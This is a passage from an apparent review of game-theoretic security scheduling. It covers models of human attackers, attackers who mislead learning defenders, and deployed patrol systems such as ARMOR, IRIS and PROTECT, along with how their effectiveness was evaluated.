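Participants in these experiments were shown the payoffs and usually the coverage probabilities. Finding the best target took two multiplications and an addition per target, which a spreadsheet can do instantly. Real attackers have to estimate the coverage first, but one who estimates it from a long patrol record and lets a program choose the target is much closer to the exact attacker than to the quantal one. A value of λ fitted to people playing for a few dollars is poor evidence about such an attacker.

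### Limiting the loss without a model of people

In 2012, Pita and colleagues proposed MATCH, a method that guards against attackers' mistakes without trying to predict human choices. It computes the attacker's best target as usual, but requires that if the attacker mistakenly chooses any other target, the defender loses at most β times what the attacker loses by it. Small mistakes can therefore do only limited harm, and the limit applies to mistakes of any size.

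The two-target game of Blum and colleagues shows the effect. If the guard covers target 1 with probability c and target 2 otherwise, the defender expects c from an attack on target 1 and −c from one on target 2. An attacker who chooses target 2 by mistake loses 1 − 2c and lowers the defender's expected payoff by 2c. With β = 1, c can be at most 1/4, so the defender expects 0.25 from an exact attacker and at least −0.25 from any attacker. With β = 10, c rises to about 0.45, and these payoffs become about 0.45 and −0.45.

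In a zero-sum game the rule has no effect, so MATCH keeps the equilibrium schedule and its guarantee, which holds even against an exact attacker. It therefore cannot exploit human error.

Pita and colleagues tested MATCH with 363 online workers, who played 8,823 games with eight targets and three guards. The workers saw all payoffs and coverage probabilities and had unlimited time. They received $1.50, plus 15 cents per point on a sample of their games. The researchers discarded the results of anyone who missed the obvious best target in two test games.

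MATCH with β = 1 did as well as or better than the quantal response schedule in more than 90% of 104 payoff tables, even though the quantal schedule used a fitted λ and the researchers had not tuned β. A good model of human choice therefore seemed to offer little advantage over simple caution.

### Subjective weights

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, suspected that quantal response had the right form but the wrong measure of a target's appeal. They replaced the expected payoff with a weighted sum of what participants could see:

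appeal of target t = w₁ × coverage + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty.

The reward is the attacker's payoff at an unguarded target, and the penalty, a negative number, is the payoff at a guarded one. In this model, called subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), the attacker chooses each target with probability proportional to exp(appeal). Nguyen and colleagues estimated weights of −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15 from 33 participants playing ten games.

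With these weights, raising a target's coverage by 10 percentage points cuts the odds of an attack on it by about 63%, as much as lowering its reward by 2.7 points would. This effect is the same whether the target's reward is 1 or 10. An attacker who calculated expected payoffs would care much more about coverage when the reward is 10. The model therefore describes people who use a rough rule instead of multiplying probabilities by payoffs.

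SUQR predicted choices much better than ordinary quantal response. On 100 payoff tables not used for fitting, a statistical test found SUQR's predictions consistent with participants' choices in 51%, against 8% for quantal response. Adding the defender's payoffs to the sum did not improve SUQR's predictions.

The two models can also lead to opposite changes in a schedule. In the two-target example above, planning against quantal response moves coverage towards the large target. Planning against SUQR with the estimated weights moves it slightly away, to about 0.65, because SUQR predicts that people avoid a heavily guarded target even when the reward is worth the risk. The expected gain is only 0.02, while the loss to an exact attacker rises by 0.20.

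### Online workers, intelligence experts and larger games

Nguyen and colleagues computed schedules against SUQR and compared them with MATCH on 22 payoff tables. In all, 547 participants, who saw the coverage probabilities, played 11,102 games. The table gives the number of payoff tables on which one schedule did significantly better than the other.

| Setting | SUQR schedule better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
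|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Online workers, 8 targets, improved MATCH | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, original weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The improved MATCH measured the attacker's mistakes with SUQR's weights and used a value of β chosen by simulating SUQR attackers. Most of SUQR's advantage then disappeared, so knowing how people weigh a target seems to matter more than which method uses that knowledge.

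The experts were 27 current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. They chose more precisely than the online workers, with a fitted λ of 0.91 against 0.77, and earned more in 34 of 44 games, but their choices were still far from optimal. The SUQR schedule did better against them than the standard schedule in all 22 payoff tables, significantly so in 19, even though its weights had been fitted to other people's choices.

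Weights fitted to one game can transfer poorly to another. In the move to 24 targets and nine guards, the weight on coverage changed from −9.85 to −15.29, and refitting the weights on 388 choices clearly improved the results. An agency could refit its weights this way only if it had enough attacks to learn from.

Nguyen and colleagues chose the payoff tables for these comparisons partly so that the competing schedules would differ. This makes differences easier to detect but gives little indication of how often they would arise in practice. They also did not report how the SUQR schedule would do against an attacker who always picks the best target. The experts come closest to skilled attackers in this research, but they too made their choices without the help of a trained program.

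### Attackers who react to success and failure

The experiments so far treated each game as separate. In 2015, Kar, Fang and colleagues ran a repeated game in which participants played poachers and could adapt from round to round. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) describes the resulting model, SHARP. Participants saw several features of each region, including its coverage probability and animal density. Those who succeeded in one kind of region tended to attack similar regions in the next round, and those who failed tended to avoid them.

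In each round, SHARP scores each kind of region by subtracting the number of failed attacks from the number of successful ones and dividing by the total. Three successes and one failure give 0.5. The average score over all rounds raises or lowers the region's appeal. For kinds of region new to participants, the model uses the scores of the most similar kinds they have seen.

The model also changes how coverage enters the calculation. When Kar and colleagues fitted SUQR to the repeated game, the weight on coverage came out positive, as if participants liked well-guarded regions. In fact, they attacked regions with low to moderate coverage and stayed away from those with very high coverage. SHARP handles this by replacing the coverage probability p with

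f(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

When γ is above 1, people treat low probabilities as lower than they are and high ones as higher. With δ = 1 and γ = 2, a 20% chance of meeting a guard feels like 6%, and an 80% chance feels like 94%. Prospect theory usually assumes the opposite distortion.

The participants learned, but not in a way that threatens a good schedule. If the defender draws each round independently, one successful attack is only weak evidence about a region's coverage. The defender could do better against participants like these by adding guards where attacks have just succeeded, but the schedule would then depend on past attacks, and a more careful attacker could learn to exploit that.

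### Quantal response as insurance

Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, argue for quantal response as a safeguard against using a wrong model of the attacker. Their argument doesn't depend on people being imprecise. In their non-zero-sum game, the defender protects a computer network by placing decoys, but does not know exactly how the attacker chooses a machine.

The loss they insure against again comes from the convention of breaking ties in the defender's favor. In a network of 16 machines, some of them copies of each other, the standard schedule left the attacker indifferent between five of them. The standard calculation predicted a payoff of −76.92 for the defender, but a quantal attacker who split attacks evenly over the tied machines reduced it to about −77.4. When Rahman and colleagues scored the machines' vulnerabilities by an older method, the predicted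 payoff was −63.09 and the actual payoff was about −80.

A schedule computed for a quantal attacker takes the split into account. It beat the standard schedule in all 144 combinations of network, scoring method, assumed λ and true λ, with gains of 0.03 to 0.49 points in the first network. The schedule designed for λ = 2 also did better when the attacker's errors followed a different statistical distribution, and when the attacker chose whichever nearly best target hurt the defender most, where it gained up to 1.08 points. It did 0.12 to 0.24 points worse than the standard schedule against attackers who concentrated on a single best target.

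The researchers also let the defender plan for a range of λ, by averaging over the range or by preparing for its worst value. Both approaches gave practically the same schedule. Its worst result was −77.37, compared with −77.45 for the standard schedule.

This is consistent with the two-target example. Payoffs in the network game run to tens of points, and an attacker with λ = 2 picks a target that is two points worse only about 2% as often as the better one. A schedule tuned to such an attacker is therefore designed for someone who maximizes almost exactly. In a zero-sum game, ties do no harm, so there is no such loss to protect against.

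Rahman and colleagues' comparison also uses a standard schedule that leaves its ties in place. They did not test the inducible and robust schedules described earlier, which remove ties or allow for them without any model of human choice. They also note that their game happens only once and that their attacker does not learn.

### How much data a model of the attacker needs

A defender has to estimate any of these models from past attacks. Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2015), in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, calculated how many attacks are enough for the fitted model to predict, with high probability, nearly as well as the best model of the same type. For a version of SUQR in which each target has its own fixed appeal, the number grows roughly as T log T, where T is the number of targets. Going from 8 targets to 16 therefore multiplies the number of attacks by between two and three.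 If all targets share the same three weights, the number grows only with the logarithm of T.

They also analyzed a much more flexible model, which assumes only that a small change in coverage cannot change the attacker's behavior abruptly. It can describe almost any attacker, but the upper bound on the data it needs contains the factor T^(T+1), which is about 134 million for eight targets. The model can do well with far less data than this bound. On records of 655 poaching attacks in a Ugandan park in 2012, it predicted the number of attacks in each area better than SUQR did. SUQR did better on the data of Kar and colleagues, which had 16 schedules with about 40 attacks on each. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the flexible model had too little data there, and that real poachers may behave in more complicated ways than online participants.

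Accurate predictions do not guarantee a good schedule. If an agency has used the same coverage for years, a model can learn exactly how often attackers hit each target under that coverage. But the agency cannot learn from the attacks in those years how attackers would respond to different coverage, which it needs to know to improve its schedule. Sinha and colleagues therefore advise collecting data on attacks against many different schedules instead of many attacks against a few.

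Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues showed in *Three Strategies to Success* that three schedules are enough to learn SUQR and similar models, provided the schedules are sufficiently different and many attacks are observed under each. In their model, each target's appeal changes linearly with its coverage, so each target has two unknown numbers, a slope and a constant. Only differences in appeal affect the attacker's choices, so one target's constant can be set to 0, leaving 2T − 1 unknowns for T targets.

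Under quantal response, the log of the ratio of attack frequencies at two targets equals the difference in their appeal, so comparing every other target with the last one gives T − 1 equations per schedule. Two schedules give 2T − 2 equations, which is one too few, but three give 3T − 3, which is enough for any game with at least two targets. Once the defender knows the appeal of each target at every level of coverage, it can predict how attackers will respond to schedules it has never used.

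This works because a quantal attacker hits each target some of the time, whereas an exact attacker would hit only the best target under each schedule and reveal little about the others. Because the attacks are random, the defender needs many of them to measure how often each target is hit. In simulations with 8 to 16 targets, Haghtalab and colleagues needed more than 2,000 attacks on each schedule to predict every target's attack probability to within about 0.02. The error shrank much more slowly when they chose the three schedules at random instead of making them clearly different.

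They found the same effect in data from earlier experiments, which had only 30 to 50 attacks per schedule. For each payoff table, they fitted the model once to the three most different schedules and once to the three most similar. The model fitted to the most different schedules predicted better for 19 of the 22 payoff tables from Nguyen and colleagues, and for 7 of the 8 from Kar and colleagues.

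A wildlife agency might collect this much data, since rangers in some areas find more than 1,000 snares a year. An airport can't, so any model of its attackers has to rely on data from volunteers. The calculations also assume that attackers respond to coverage in the same way throughout. A poacher who knows that rangers are fitting a model to past attacks might choose some attacks to mislead them.

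## Theory and simulation: attackers who mislead a defender that learns

An attacker who knows how the defender learns from past attacks can give up some gains now so that the defender fits a wrong model, then gain more once the guards have moved.

### How a false pattern moves the guards

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, in *Decoding the Imitation Security Game*, work through an example with one guard and two targets.

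| Target | Defender's payoff, unguarded / guarded | Attacker's payoff, unguarded / guarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 / 10 | 10 / 1 |
| 2 | −100 / 1 | 0 / −1 |

Against an attacker who always picks the better target, the defender should guard target 1 every day. The attacker then gets 1 there and 0 at target 2, so they attack target 1 and the defender earns 10.

Now suppose the defender fits quantal response to past attacks to estimate λ, the attacker's precision. The attacker starts splitting attacks evenly between the targets. With the guard at target 1, this earns the attacker 0.5 per attack instead of 1. The defender sees no preference for the better target, estimates λ = 0, and concludes that attacks fall at random. Against random attacks, the defender loses 45 on average by guarding target 1 and 9.5 by guarding target 2, so the guard moves to target 2. If the attacker keeps splitting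 attacks evenly, it earns 4.5 per attack on average. The attacker gives up 0.5 per attack at first to gain 3.5 per attack later, and the defender's payoff falls from 10 to −9.5.

An attacker does even better by misleading the defender only until the guard moves. The attacker can then hit target 1 every time, gaining 10 while the defender loses 20, until the defender refits the model.

Nguyen and colleagues proved that an attacker in a zero-sum game gains nothing by faking a value of λ and keeping up the pretense, because the defender answers each fake λ with the schedule that hurts such an attacker most. But an attacker who stops pretending can gain until the defender notices. In the earlier zero-sum game with targets worth 10 and 5, an attacker who faked λ = 0.1 and then switched would collect 4.45 per attack during that time, compared with 3.33 at equilibrium.

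They counter this by having the defender decide in advance which schedule to use for each range of estimated λ. The defender picks one range to steer the attacker toward and gives it the schedule that is best for the defender among those that make the attacker prefer that range. Every other range gets the schedule that is worst for the attacker. On generated games with 20 to 100 targets, this recovered much of the defender's loss. Attackers facing an unsuspecting defender faked low values of λ, while those facing the counter responded almost optimally, with λ near the highest value allowed.

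### Pretending to want something else

An attacker can also lie about its preferences. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds and nothing otherwise. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A, 1 from a successful attack on B, and 0 if the guard is at the attacked target.

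If the defender learns these payoffs correctly, the schedule covers A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. The attacker then expects 3/4 from either target and, by the usual convention, picks A, which gives the defender a payoff of −1/4. Suppose the attacker instead behaves throughout as if A were worth only 1. The defender learns to cover each target half the time, so the attacker earns 3/2 by hitting A and the defender's payoff drops to −1/2.

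The false preferences in this example make the game look zero-sum. Gan and colleagues proved that the attacker always has an optimal lie of this kind, which leads the defender to the maximin schedule, the one with the highest guaranteed payoff whichever target the attacker hits. The defender could have computed that schedule without studying the attacker. The lie is optimal because the defender can secure the maximin payoff, here −1/2, against any attacker, real or pretended. The learned schedule must therefore give the defender at least −1/2 at the attacked target, which takes a coverage of at least 1/2, and the maximin schedule covers both targets at exactly this minimum.

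The loss is this small under the assumptions that neither side loses anything during the learning phase and that the attacker never drops the pretense, since a change would reveal the lie. Without the second assumption, the attacker could act as if B were worth 3 and A only 1. The defender would learn to cover A a quarter of the time. If the attacker then switched to A, the defender would lose an average of 3/4 per attack until the schedule changed again.

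The proposed defense is for the defender to announce in advance which schedule it will use for each set of preferences it might learn. For example, the defender could always cover B with probability 0.01 less than the optimum for the learned preferences. An attacker who pretends that A is worth 1 would then have to attack B to keep up the pretense, and would earn about 1/2 instead of the 3/4 it would earn by acting honestly. This rule is only an illustration, since an honest attacker would also move to B, where the defender would lose 0.76.

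Gan and colleagues therefore look for the policy that keeps the largest share of the payoff the defender would get against an honest attacker, in the worst case over a finite list of possible attackers. Their algorithm finds this policy quickly, and under it the attacker does best by being honest. In random games, for instance with 50 targets, 10 guards and 100 possible attackers, the defender lost very little by ignoring manipulation. But a security agency can hardly rule out an attacker whose payoffs exactly oppose the defender's, and when the researchers added one, the loss became large because every other attacker could imitate it.

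### Lies over several rounds

These two models treat learning as a single step. *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) models it over two or three rounds. The defender starts with a probability for each type of attacker, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every attack, and reassigns the guards.

Suppose rangers think a poacher is equally likely to be after ivory or bushmeat, and expect an ivory poacher to strike in the north 90% of the time and a bushmeat hunter 10% of the time. One attack in the south lowers their estimate of the chance that he is after ivory from 50% to 10%. If they had started at 99%, the same attack would have lowered it only to 92%. This is why the attackers in the simulations lied most when the defender was unsure of their type. They also lied more when there were more targets, and less when there were nearly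 enough guards to cover every target. In three-round games, an attacker who lied in the first round tended to repeat the lie in the second.

The defender can counter this by allowing for deception when learning from attacks. If the rangers think an ivory poacher might strike in the south half the time to mislead them, an attack there lowers their estimate of the probability that he wants ivory only to 36%. Nguyen and colleagues computed equilibria in which both sides take deception into account, and compared them with a defender who assumes attackers are honest. Over 220 random games with five targets and three rounds, the defender who assumed honesty lost significantly, and planning for deception removed most of that loss. But the defender needs a plan for every possible history of attacks. A game with five targets and three rounds has 31 histories and took more than 24 minutes to solve,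 while ten rounds would give more than two million histories.

They also proved that an attacker may gain nothing by misleading the defender. In a game with two targets, two types of attacker and one guard, where the defender announces a single mixed strategy each round, there is an equilibrium in which the attacker always takes the best immediate target. They have not extended this result to larger games.

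Nguyen and Sinha (2023), in *Behavioral Learning in Security Games*, study a longer contest that resembles ranger patrols. In each of four or eight rounds, the defender refits a model to all past attacks and computes a new schedule, and the attacker makes up to 50 attacks. The attacker uses machine learning to plan the whole sequence at once. A program simulates the defender's learning and scheduling, calculates how a small change in one round's attacks would alter every later schedule, and adjusts the plan step by step.

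In four-round games with 12 targets, the attacker's average payoff per round was 1.03 when both sides used quantal response, compared with 0.03 when both played the standard equilibrium. If the attacker planned against quantal response but the defender used SUQR or SHARP, which are more elaborate models of human choice, the payoff fell to 0.41 and 0.20 respectively. Manipulation left the attacker worse off in one case, when it planned against SHARP but the defender used quantal response. Nguyen and Sinha conclude that an attacker who doesn't know the defender's model should assume a simple one. The gain per round was smaller over eight rounds than over four, because lies told late in the game can influence few remaining rounds.

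The comparison does not isolate the effect of lying, because the defender plays the equilibrium in the honest baseline but uses a schedule designed for imprecise people when manipulated. An exact attacker could exploit that schedule even without trying to deceive the defender. Nguyen and Sinha leave countermeasures to future work.

### Honest attacks at misleading times

An attacker can mislead a learning defender without choosing a bad target. In *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the defender knows the attackers' payoffs but not how many targets they will hit in each round. In one example with two targets and one guard, only two schedules matter.

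| Schedule | Defender's payoff, one target attacked | Defender's payoff, both attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated: always guard target 2 | −1/4 | 3/4 |
| Split: target 1 one third of the time, target 2 otherwise | 7/12 | 1/2 |

The concentrated schedule does better than the split schedule if the attackers hit both targets in more than 10 of every 13 rounds. Suppose the defender always uses whichever schedule would have done better against the attacks so far, and the attackers hit one target in rounds 2, 6 and 10 of every 13 and both targets in the rest. Before each single attack, the past attacks favour the concentrated schedule, so the defender uses it exactly when it does badly. After the single attack, the split schedule has the better record, and the defender uses it for the next three double attacks. This defender earns at most 4.5 every 13 rounds, while keeping either schedule throughout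 would earn 6.75, so the total gap grows for as long as the attackers continue.

Chen and colleagues fix this by adding random noise to the attack counts before computing each schedule, so the attackers can't predict the defender's choice when the decision is close. The total shortfall against the best fixed schedule then grows at most with the square root of the number of rounds, but in this example the guaranteed limit is smaller than the misled defender's loss only after about 6,400 rounds. In their simulation of the example, a competing method that settled on the split schedule beat the noisy method. They attribute this to the example's construction, which makes the two schedules equally good over a full cycle.

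### Reacting slowly

An attacker benefits from misleading a defender only if the defender reacts soon enough for the attacker to care. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) use this to design a defense in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*. The attacker in their model values a payoff one round later at a fraction γ of the same payoff now. If payoffs are between 0 and 1 and the defender waits D rounds before using any attack as evidence, the attacker can gain at most γ^D/(1 − γ) from a misleading attack, and so will never sacrifice more than that in the current round to make one.

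To keep the sacrifice below 0.05, the defender must wait 53 rounds if γ is 0.9 and 761 if γ is 0.99. The learning method must also tolerate the small lies that remain. The proposed method keeps a minimum coverage for each target. When the attacker hits a target, the defender raises that target's minimum to just below its current coverage, leaving a margin for lies. The number of attacks needed to find a good schedule grows roughly in proportion to the number of targets, whereas with the previous best method it grew with the cube of the number of targets. If the defender doesn't know γ, it can run several copies of the method with different delays, but it loses some performance.

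The delay also slows down honest learning, and no delay works against an attacker with unlimited patience, which is the kind Gan and colleagues assume.

Attackers who learn can be misled in similar ways. In *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026), a leader first rewards one of the follower's options until its record looks good, then changes strategy while the follower still favors it. In one class of games, this earns the leader strictly more than the Stackelberg value.

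### What the attacker must know and endure

All the models with a lying attacker assume that the attacker understands how the defender turns attacks into schedules. Only Nguyen and Sinha measured the effect of a wrong guess, which in their main example removed 60% to 80% of the attacker's gain from lying.

The models differ more in how patient they assume the attacker is. The one-step models count only the payoff after the defender has finished learning, so the attacker is in effect infinitely patient. The repeated games last two to eight rounds and weight each round equally. Haghtalab and colleagues discount future payoffs. Chen and colleagues let each attacker take the best targets in every round, so the patient party is whoever arranges the sequence.

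In the models with deliberate lies, a single attacker also takes all the losses from lying and gets all the benefit. If there were fifty independent poachers instead, one who attacked at random would lose 0.5 per attack in the first example, barely change the estimate of λ, and share any benefit with the other 49. Deception is therefore a more plausible threat from an organized gang than from independent poachers. It also requires an attacker who can strike repeatedly, which fits a poacher setting snares in a park much better than someone bombing an airport.

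### A fixed schedule or a learned one

False attacks cannot change a schedule that ignores attacks. But if that schedule was computed from wrong payoffs, it stays wrong, while a defender who learns can improve it. The game with targets A and B shows both the risk of learning from false attacks and the risk of keeping a wrong schedule.

| Defender's policy | Coverage of A / B | Defender's payoff |
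|---|---|---|
| Fixed, attacker's payoffs correct | 3/4, 1/4 | −1/4 |
| Fixed, attacker's payoffs swapped by mistake | 1/4, 3/4 | −3/4 |
| Fixed, maximin | 1/2, 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Learned, honest attacker | 3/4, 1/4 | −1/4 |
| Learned, attacker lies consistently | 1/2, 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Learned, attacker lies and then switches | 1/4, 3/4 | −3/4, until the defender relearns |

A defender with badly wrong beliefs about the attacker gains by learning, even if the attacker lies consistently. But a defender who starts from the maximin schedule gains only if the attacker is honest or impatient, and can lose if the attacker lies and then switches behavior.

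Past attacks reveal what attackers want but not how much the defender would lose at each target, so they cannot correct errors in the defender's own values under either policy. Learning the attacker's payoffs is useful only in general-sum games, where an attacker can also gain by consistently misleading the defender.

The defender can limit the risk by setting a minimum coverage for each target when learning the schedule. In the same game, a learned schedule that covers each target at least 40% of the time earns the defender −0.4 against an honest attacker and at worst −0.6 against a deceptive one, compared with −0.5 for the maximin schedule. A higher minimum reduces both the possible gain and the possible loss from learning.

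## Deployed systems: airports, flights, ports and trains

Security agencies have scheduled real patrols by sampling from computed mixed strategies since 2007. Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California built the five best-documented systems with the agencies that use them. Members of the group also wrote most of the evaluations, and the agencies keep much of the data secret, so outsiders have had little chance to check the results.

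| System | Agency | What the software randomizes | Attacker it plans for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Los Angeles airport police | Road checkpoints and dog patrols | Several types, each of whom knows the probabilities and best-responds |
| IRIS | Federal Air Marshal Service | Which international flights carry marshals | Knows the probabilities and best-responds |
| GUARDS | Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | How limited resources are split among airport security activities | Perfectly rational |
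| PROTECT | Coast Guard | Start times, routes and activities of boat patrols | Quantal response with λ = 1.5 |
| TRUSTS and its successor MOPSS | Los Angeles Sheriff's Department | Where officers check tickets and patrol on trains and in stations | Fare evaders who weigh the expected fine against the ticket price, with other models for terrorists and thieves |

### Airports and flights

ARMOR chooses where Los Angeles airport police set up checkpoints on the roads into the airport and which terminals their dog teams patrol. It solves a separate game for each time slot because a target's value changes with the number of passengers (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010, *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*).

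The police can force a checkpoint, forbid one, or require at least one in a given period, and they can edit the finished schedule by hand. According to *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, the software warns users when their changes seem to weaken the randomization. Jain and colleagues give the example of a constraint that produces a checkpoint the computed schedule would hardly ever use. That kind of warning would miss a rule against repeating checkpoints, since each checkpoint chosen under the rule looks ordinary on its own. This may not have mattered in practice, because Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) report in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* that the police had not used their ability to modify the schedules.

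IRIS handles a much larger problem. One test region had 2,571 flights in a week, so a user entering four payoffs per flight would have had to enter 10,284 values. IRIS instead calculates the payoffs from general attributes of the flights, for which the user entered 114 values. Users can change the payoffs of a single flight, ask for another draw from the same mixed strategy, or reassign marshals by hand. Repeated redrawing would weaken the randomization, but Jain and colleagues say users rarely ask for another draw.

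Air marshal schedules can also leak information, because a passenger who recognizes a marshal on one flight learns something about other flights. In January 2018, a maximum-entropy scheduler was in pre-deployment testing for the air marshal service. It would keep the coverage probabilities but mix the assignments more thoroughly. Xu and colleagues argued in a conference paper that July that agencies could add such a scheduler to their existing systems, but they reported no deployment. It is unclear whether the service ever adopted the scheduler.

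*GUARDS*, by Pita, Tambe and colleagues, describes a system they built to help the TSA allocate resources at more than 400 airports, where the agency must choose among hundreds of security activities. In 2012 the TSA was still evaluating the system.

### Ports

The Coast Guard began using PROTECT in Boston in April 2011. Defense Media Network reports that the Coast Guard chose Boston as the test port partly for its relatively simple geography. In *PROTECT*, Shieh, An and colleagues (2012) describe each patrol as a loop through some of the port's nine patrol areas that starts and ends at the base. In each area the crew carries out a shorter or longer activity, and longer ones are more likely to catch an attacker.

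Many loops cover the same areas with the same activities in a different order. These loops are equally good in the model, so PROTECT picks among them with equal probability, which is the most random way to choose. It also picks the start time uniformly at random.

PROTECT was the first deployed system to model the attacker as imprecise. Coast Guard experts estimated that λ was between 0.5 and 4, and the researchers chose 1.5 because it gave the best average result over that range. At this value, an attacker chooses a target worth one point less than another about 22% as often. This attacker is more precise than the laboratory volunteers, but the value is still a guess about terrorists, unsupported by attack data. Because the Boston game was zero-sum, the Coast Guard also gave up the guarantee that the standard schedule would have provided.

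In return, the PROTECT schedule may have gained some protection against errors in carrying it out. Shieh and colleagues simulated crews whose coverage of each target differed from the planned probability by up to 0.1 or 0.2. The schedule computed for λ = 1.5 then beat the standard one against every attacker they tried, up to λ = 6. The standard schedule makes several targets equally attractive, so an attacker can exploit a shortfall at any of them. The PROTECT schedule usually has only one worst target, so random shortfalls elsewhere do less damage.

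An attacker who learns from observation learns the coverage that crews actually deliver. The zero-sum guarantee holds only if crews carry out the planned schedule. If emergencies keep pulling a port's boats off patrol, a target could be badly covered even though the schedule was computed correctly, and an attacker could discover this from a few months of notes.

Coast Guard users in Boston were suspicious of real randomness. One complained that patrols kept returning to the same area, which they did because it was far more valuable than the areas they rarely visited. Another noticed that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in a 60-day test. If 60 start hours are drawn uniformly at random from 24, each hour has a (23/24)^60, or about 8%, chance of never being drawn, so on average nearly two hours of the day will go unused. The researchers had to write a briefing to explain probability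 to laypeople. Changing the schedule to satisfy the complaints would have introduced a regularity that an attacker could find.

### Trains

Los Angeles trains had no ticket barriers, so the Sheriff's Department relied on officers to check tickets. TRUSTS computed random patrol schedules for them, but officers often could not follow these. An officer who stops to write a citation misses the next train and can no longer follow the rest of the schedule.

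Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, in *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, handled delays with a plan that covers every combination of station and time. After a delay, the officer presses a button on a phone and gets a new route from there. In simulations of one train line, raising the chance of a delay from 0% to 5% increased fare evasion from 11.2% to 43.9% under one version of the rigid schedules and to 74.3% under another. Fare evasion hardly changed under the new plans.

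The model's fare evaders are riders with fixed daily trips who know the inspection probabilities and buy a ticket only if the expected fine is at least the $1.50 fare. The later system, MOPSS, adds two games, one against terrorists and one against thieves and robbers. The terrorists study the line carefully before they strike. The thieves and robbers move from station to station looking for opportunities, know the patrol probabilities only roughly, and guess where the officers are from what they see at the moment. This model of thieves and robbers comes from *Opportunistic Security Game* by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues.

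### Why success is hard to measure

In an article subtitled "Is There a Chink in your ARMOR?", Taylor and colleagues explain why the usual tests of a security measure fail at an airport. Attacks are so rare that a year without one is almost no evidence that the measure works. Deterrence may be the main benefit, but nobody can count the attacks it prevented. Switching the system off on some days for comparison might endanger travelers. Useful data, such as arrest statistics for other parts of the airport, are often confidential.

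An experiment comparing two scheduling methods could mislead even if it ran for months. Jain and colleagues point out that attackers respond to the schedule they have been watching, so if the police alternated between the methods, attackers would react to the mixture rather than to either one alone. Everything else that affects security would also have to stay constant for the comparison to be fair.

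Taylor and colleagues note that ARMOR succeeds at its job of protecting Los Angeles airport if it drives an attacker to another target. The effect on public safety depends on what that target is.

Published evaluations of these systems combine several imperfect kinds of evidence. The easiest to produce is the model's own score for a schedule. In one set of calculations with real ARMOR payoffs, the police received an average payoff of 1.11 with three dog teams on the computed schedule, and −1.47 with six teams assigned to terminals with equal probability. The way attackers broke ties made little difference in the dog-patrol games, although it can matter a great deal in other general-sum games. These calculations used the same model to produce the schedule and to score it, so if the payoffs are wrong, both the schedule and its score are wrong.

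### Comparisons with the old schedules

Before ARMOR, the airport police ran one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day, and rotated it through the roads in a repeating sequence. According to Jain and colleagues, the police added some random changes, but the schedules still had clear patterns, and the checkpoint was never on the same road two days in a row.

That last rule alone lets an attacker avoid every checkpoint by using the road that had one the day before. An attacker who picked one of the five roads at random would meet a checkpoint on a fifth of days. As at the two gates, an attacker could learn the rule from a few weeks of notes.

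Jain and colleagues tested this with a simulated attacker that watched for up to 100 days, recorded the checkpoints, and calculated how confident it could be about which sequences would recur. The defender had one checkpoint to place on one of five roads, and the terminals had random values from 1 to 10. The computed schedule gave the defender a better average payoff than either a repeating cycle or a random schedule that never used the same road twice in a row.

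This simulation is the closest any of the evaluations comes to testing a learning attacker, and the result fits the theory. But unlike the old schedules, the computed one had no sequence to learn and also gave more coverage to valuable targets. Jain and colleagues did not test a schedule with the right weights and a rule against repeats, so the simulation doesn't separate the two effects. The attacker also faced new schedules drawn by the software, not the checkpoints that the police actually set up.

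Shieh and colleagues compared real patrol records from before and after Boston adopted PROTECT. Before, boat patrols peaked on one day of the week and dropped off on another, and on some days crews visited valuable areas less often than minor ones. Afterwards, the weekly dip disappeared and the more valuable areas got more visits throughout the week. Readers can't measure the change because the researchers blurred the scale of the published graphs for security and redrew the patrol areas between the two periods.

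Removing the old weekly pattern was an improvement, because an attacker could easily have learned it by counting boats. But counts of visits per weekday do not show whether a patrol on Monday makes one on Tuesday less likely, or whether a boat seen in one area tends to go to a particular area next.

### Seizures and arrests

Jain and colleagues report that checkpoints at Los Angeles airport found 30 drug-related offenses in 2008, up from 4 in the 15 months before the ARMOR software arrived. In January 2009, seven stops found firearms, and one vehicle contained 22 guns.

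The increase is hard to attribute to the schedule, because the police also went from one checkpoint a day to several. Jain and colleagues themselves warn against drawing strong conclusions. The share of potential attackers that the police caught can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many armed drivers got through, though Taylor and colleagues suggest it was high. ARMOR's checkpoints had inspected 285,589 vehicles by then. If January was a typical month, the police found a gun in about one of every 2,300 vehicles they inspected.

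Most of these drivers had probably not studied the checkpoints. Catching someone with a pistol in the car on the way to collect a relative shows that checkpoints find guns, and a better-placed checkpoint on a busy road finds more of them, but a patient observer might still find a gap.

The Boston figures also do not isolate PROTECT's effect. The Coast Guard had no documented reports of illicit activity from its patrols before PROTECT and received several afterwards, with no additional boats or crews. But crews had also received better guidance on how to patrol, and Shieh and colleagues credit the improvement to both changes together.

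### Experts and mock attackers

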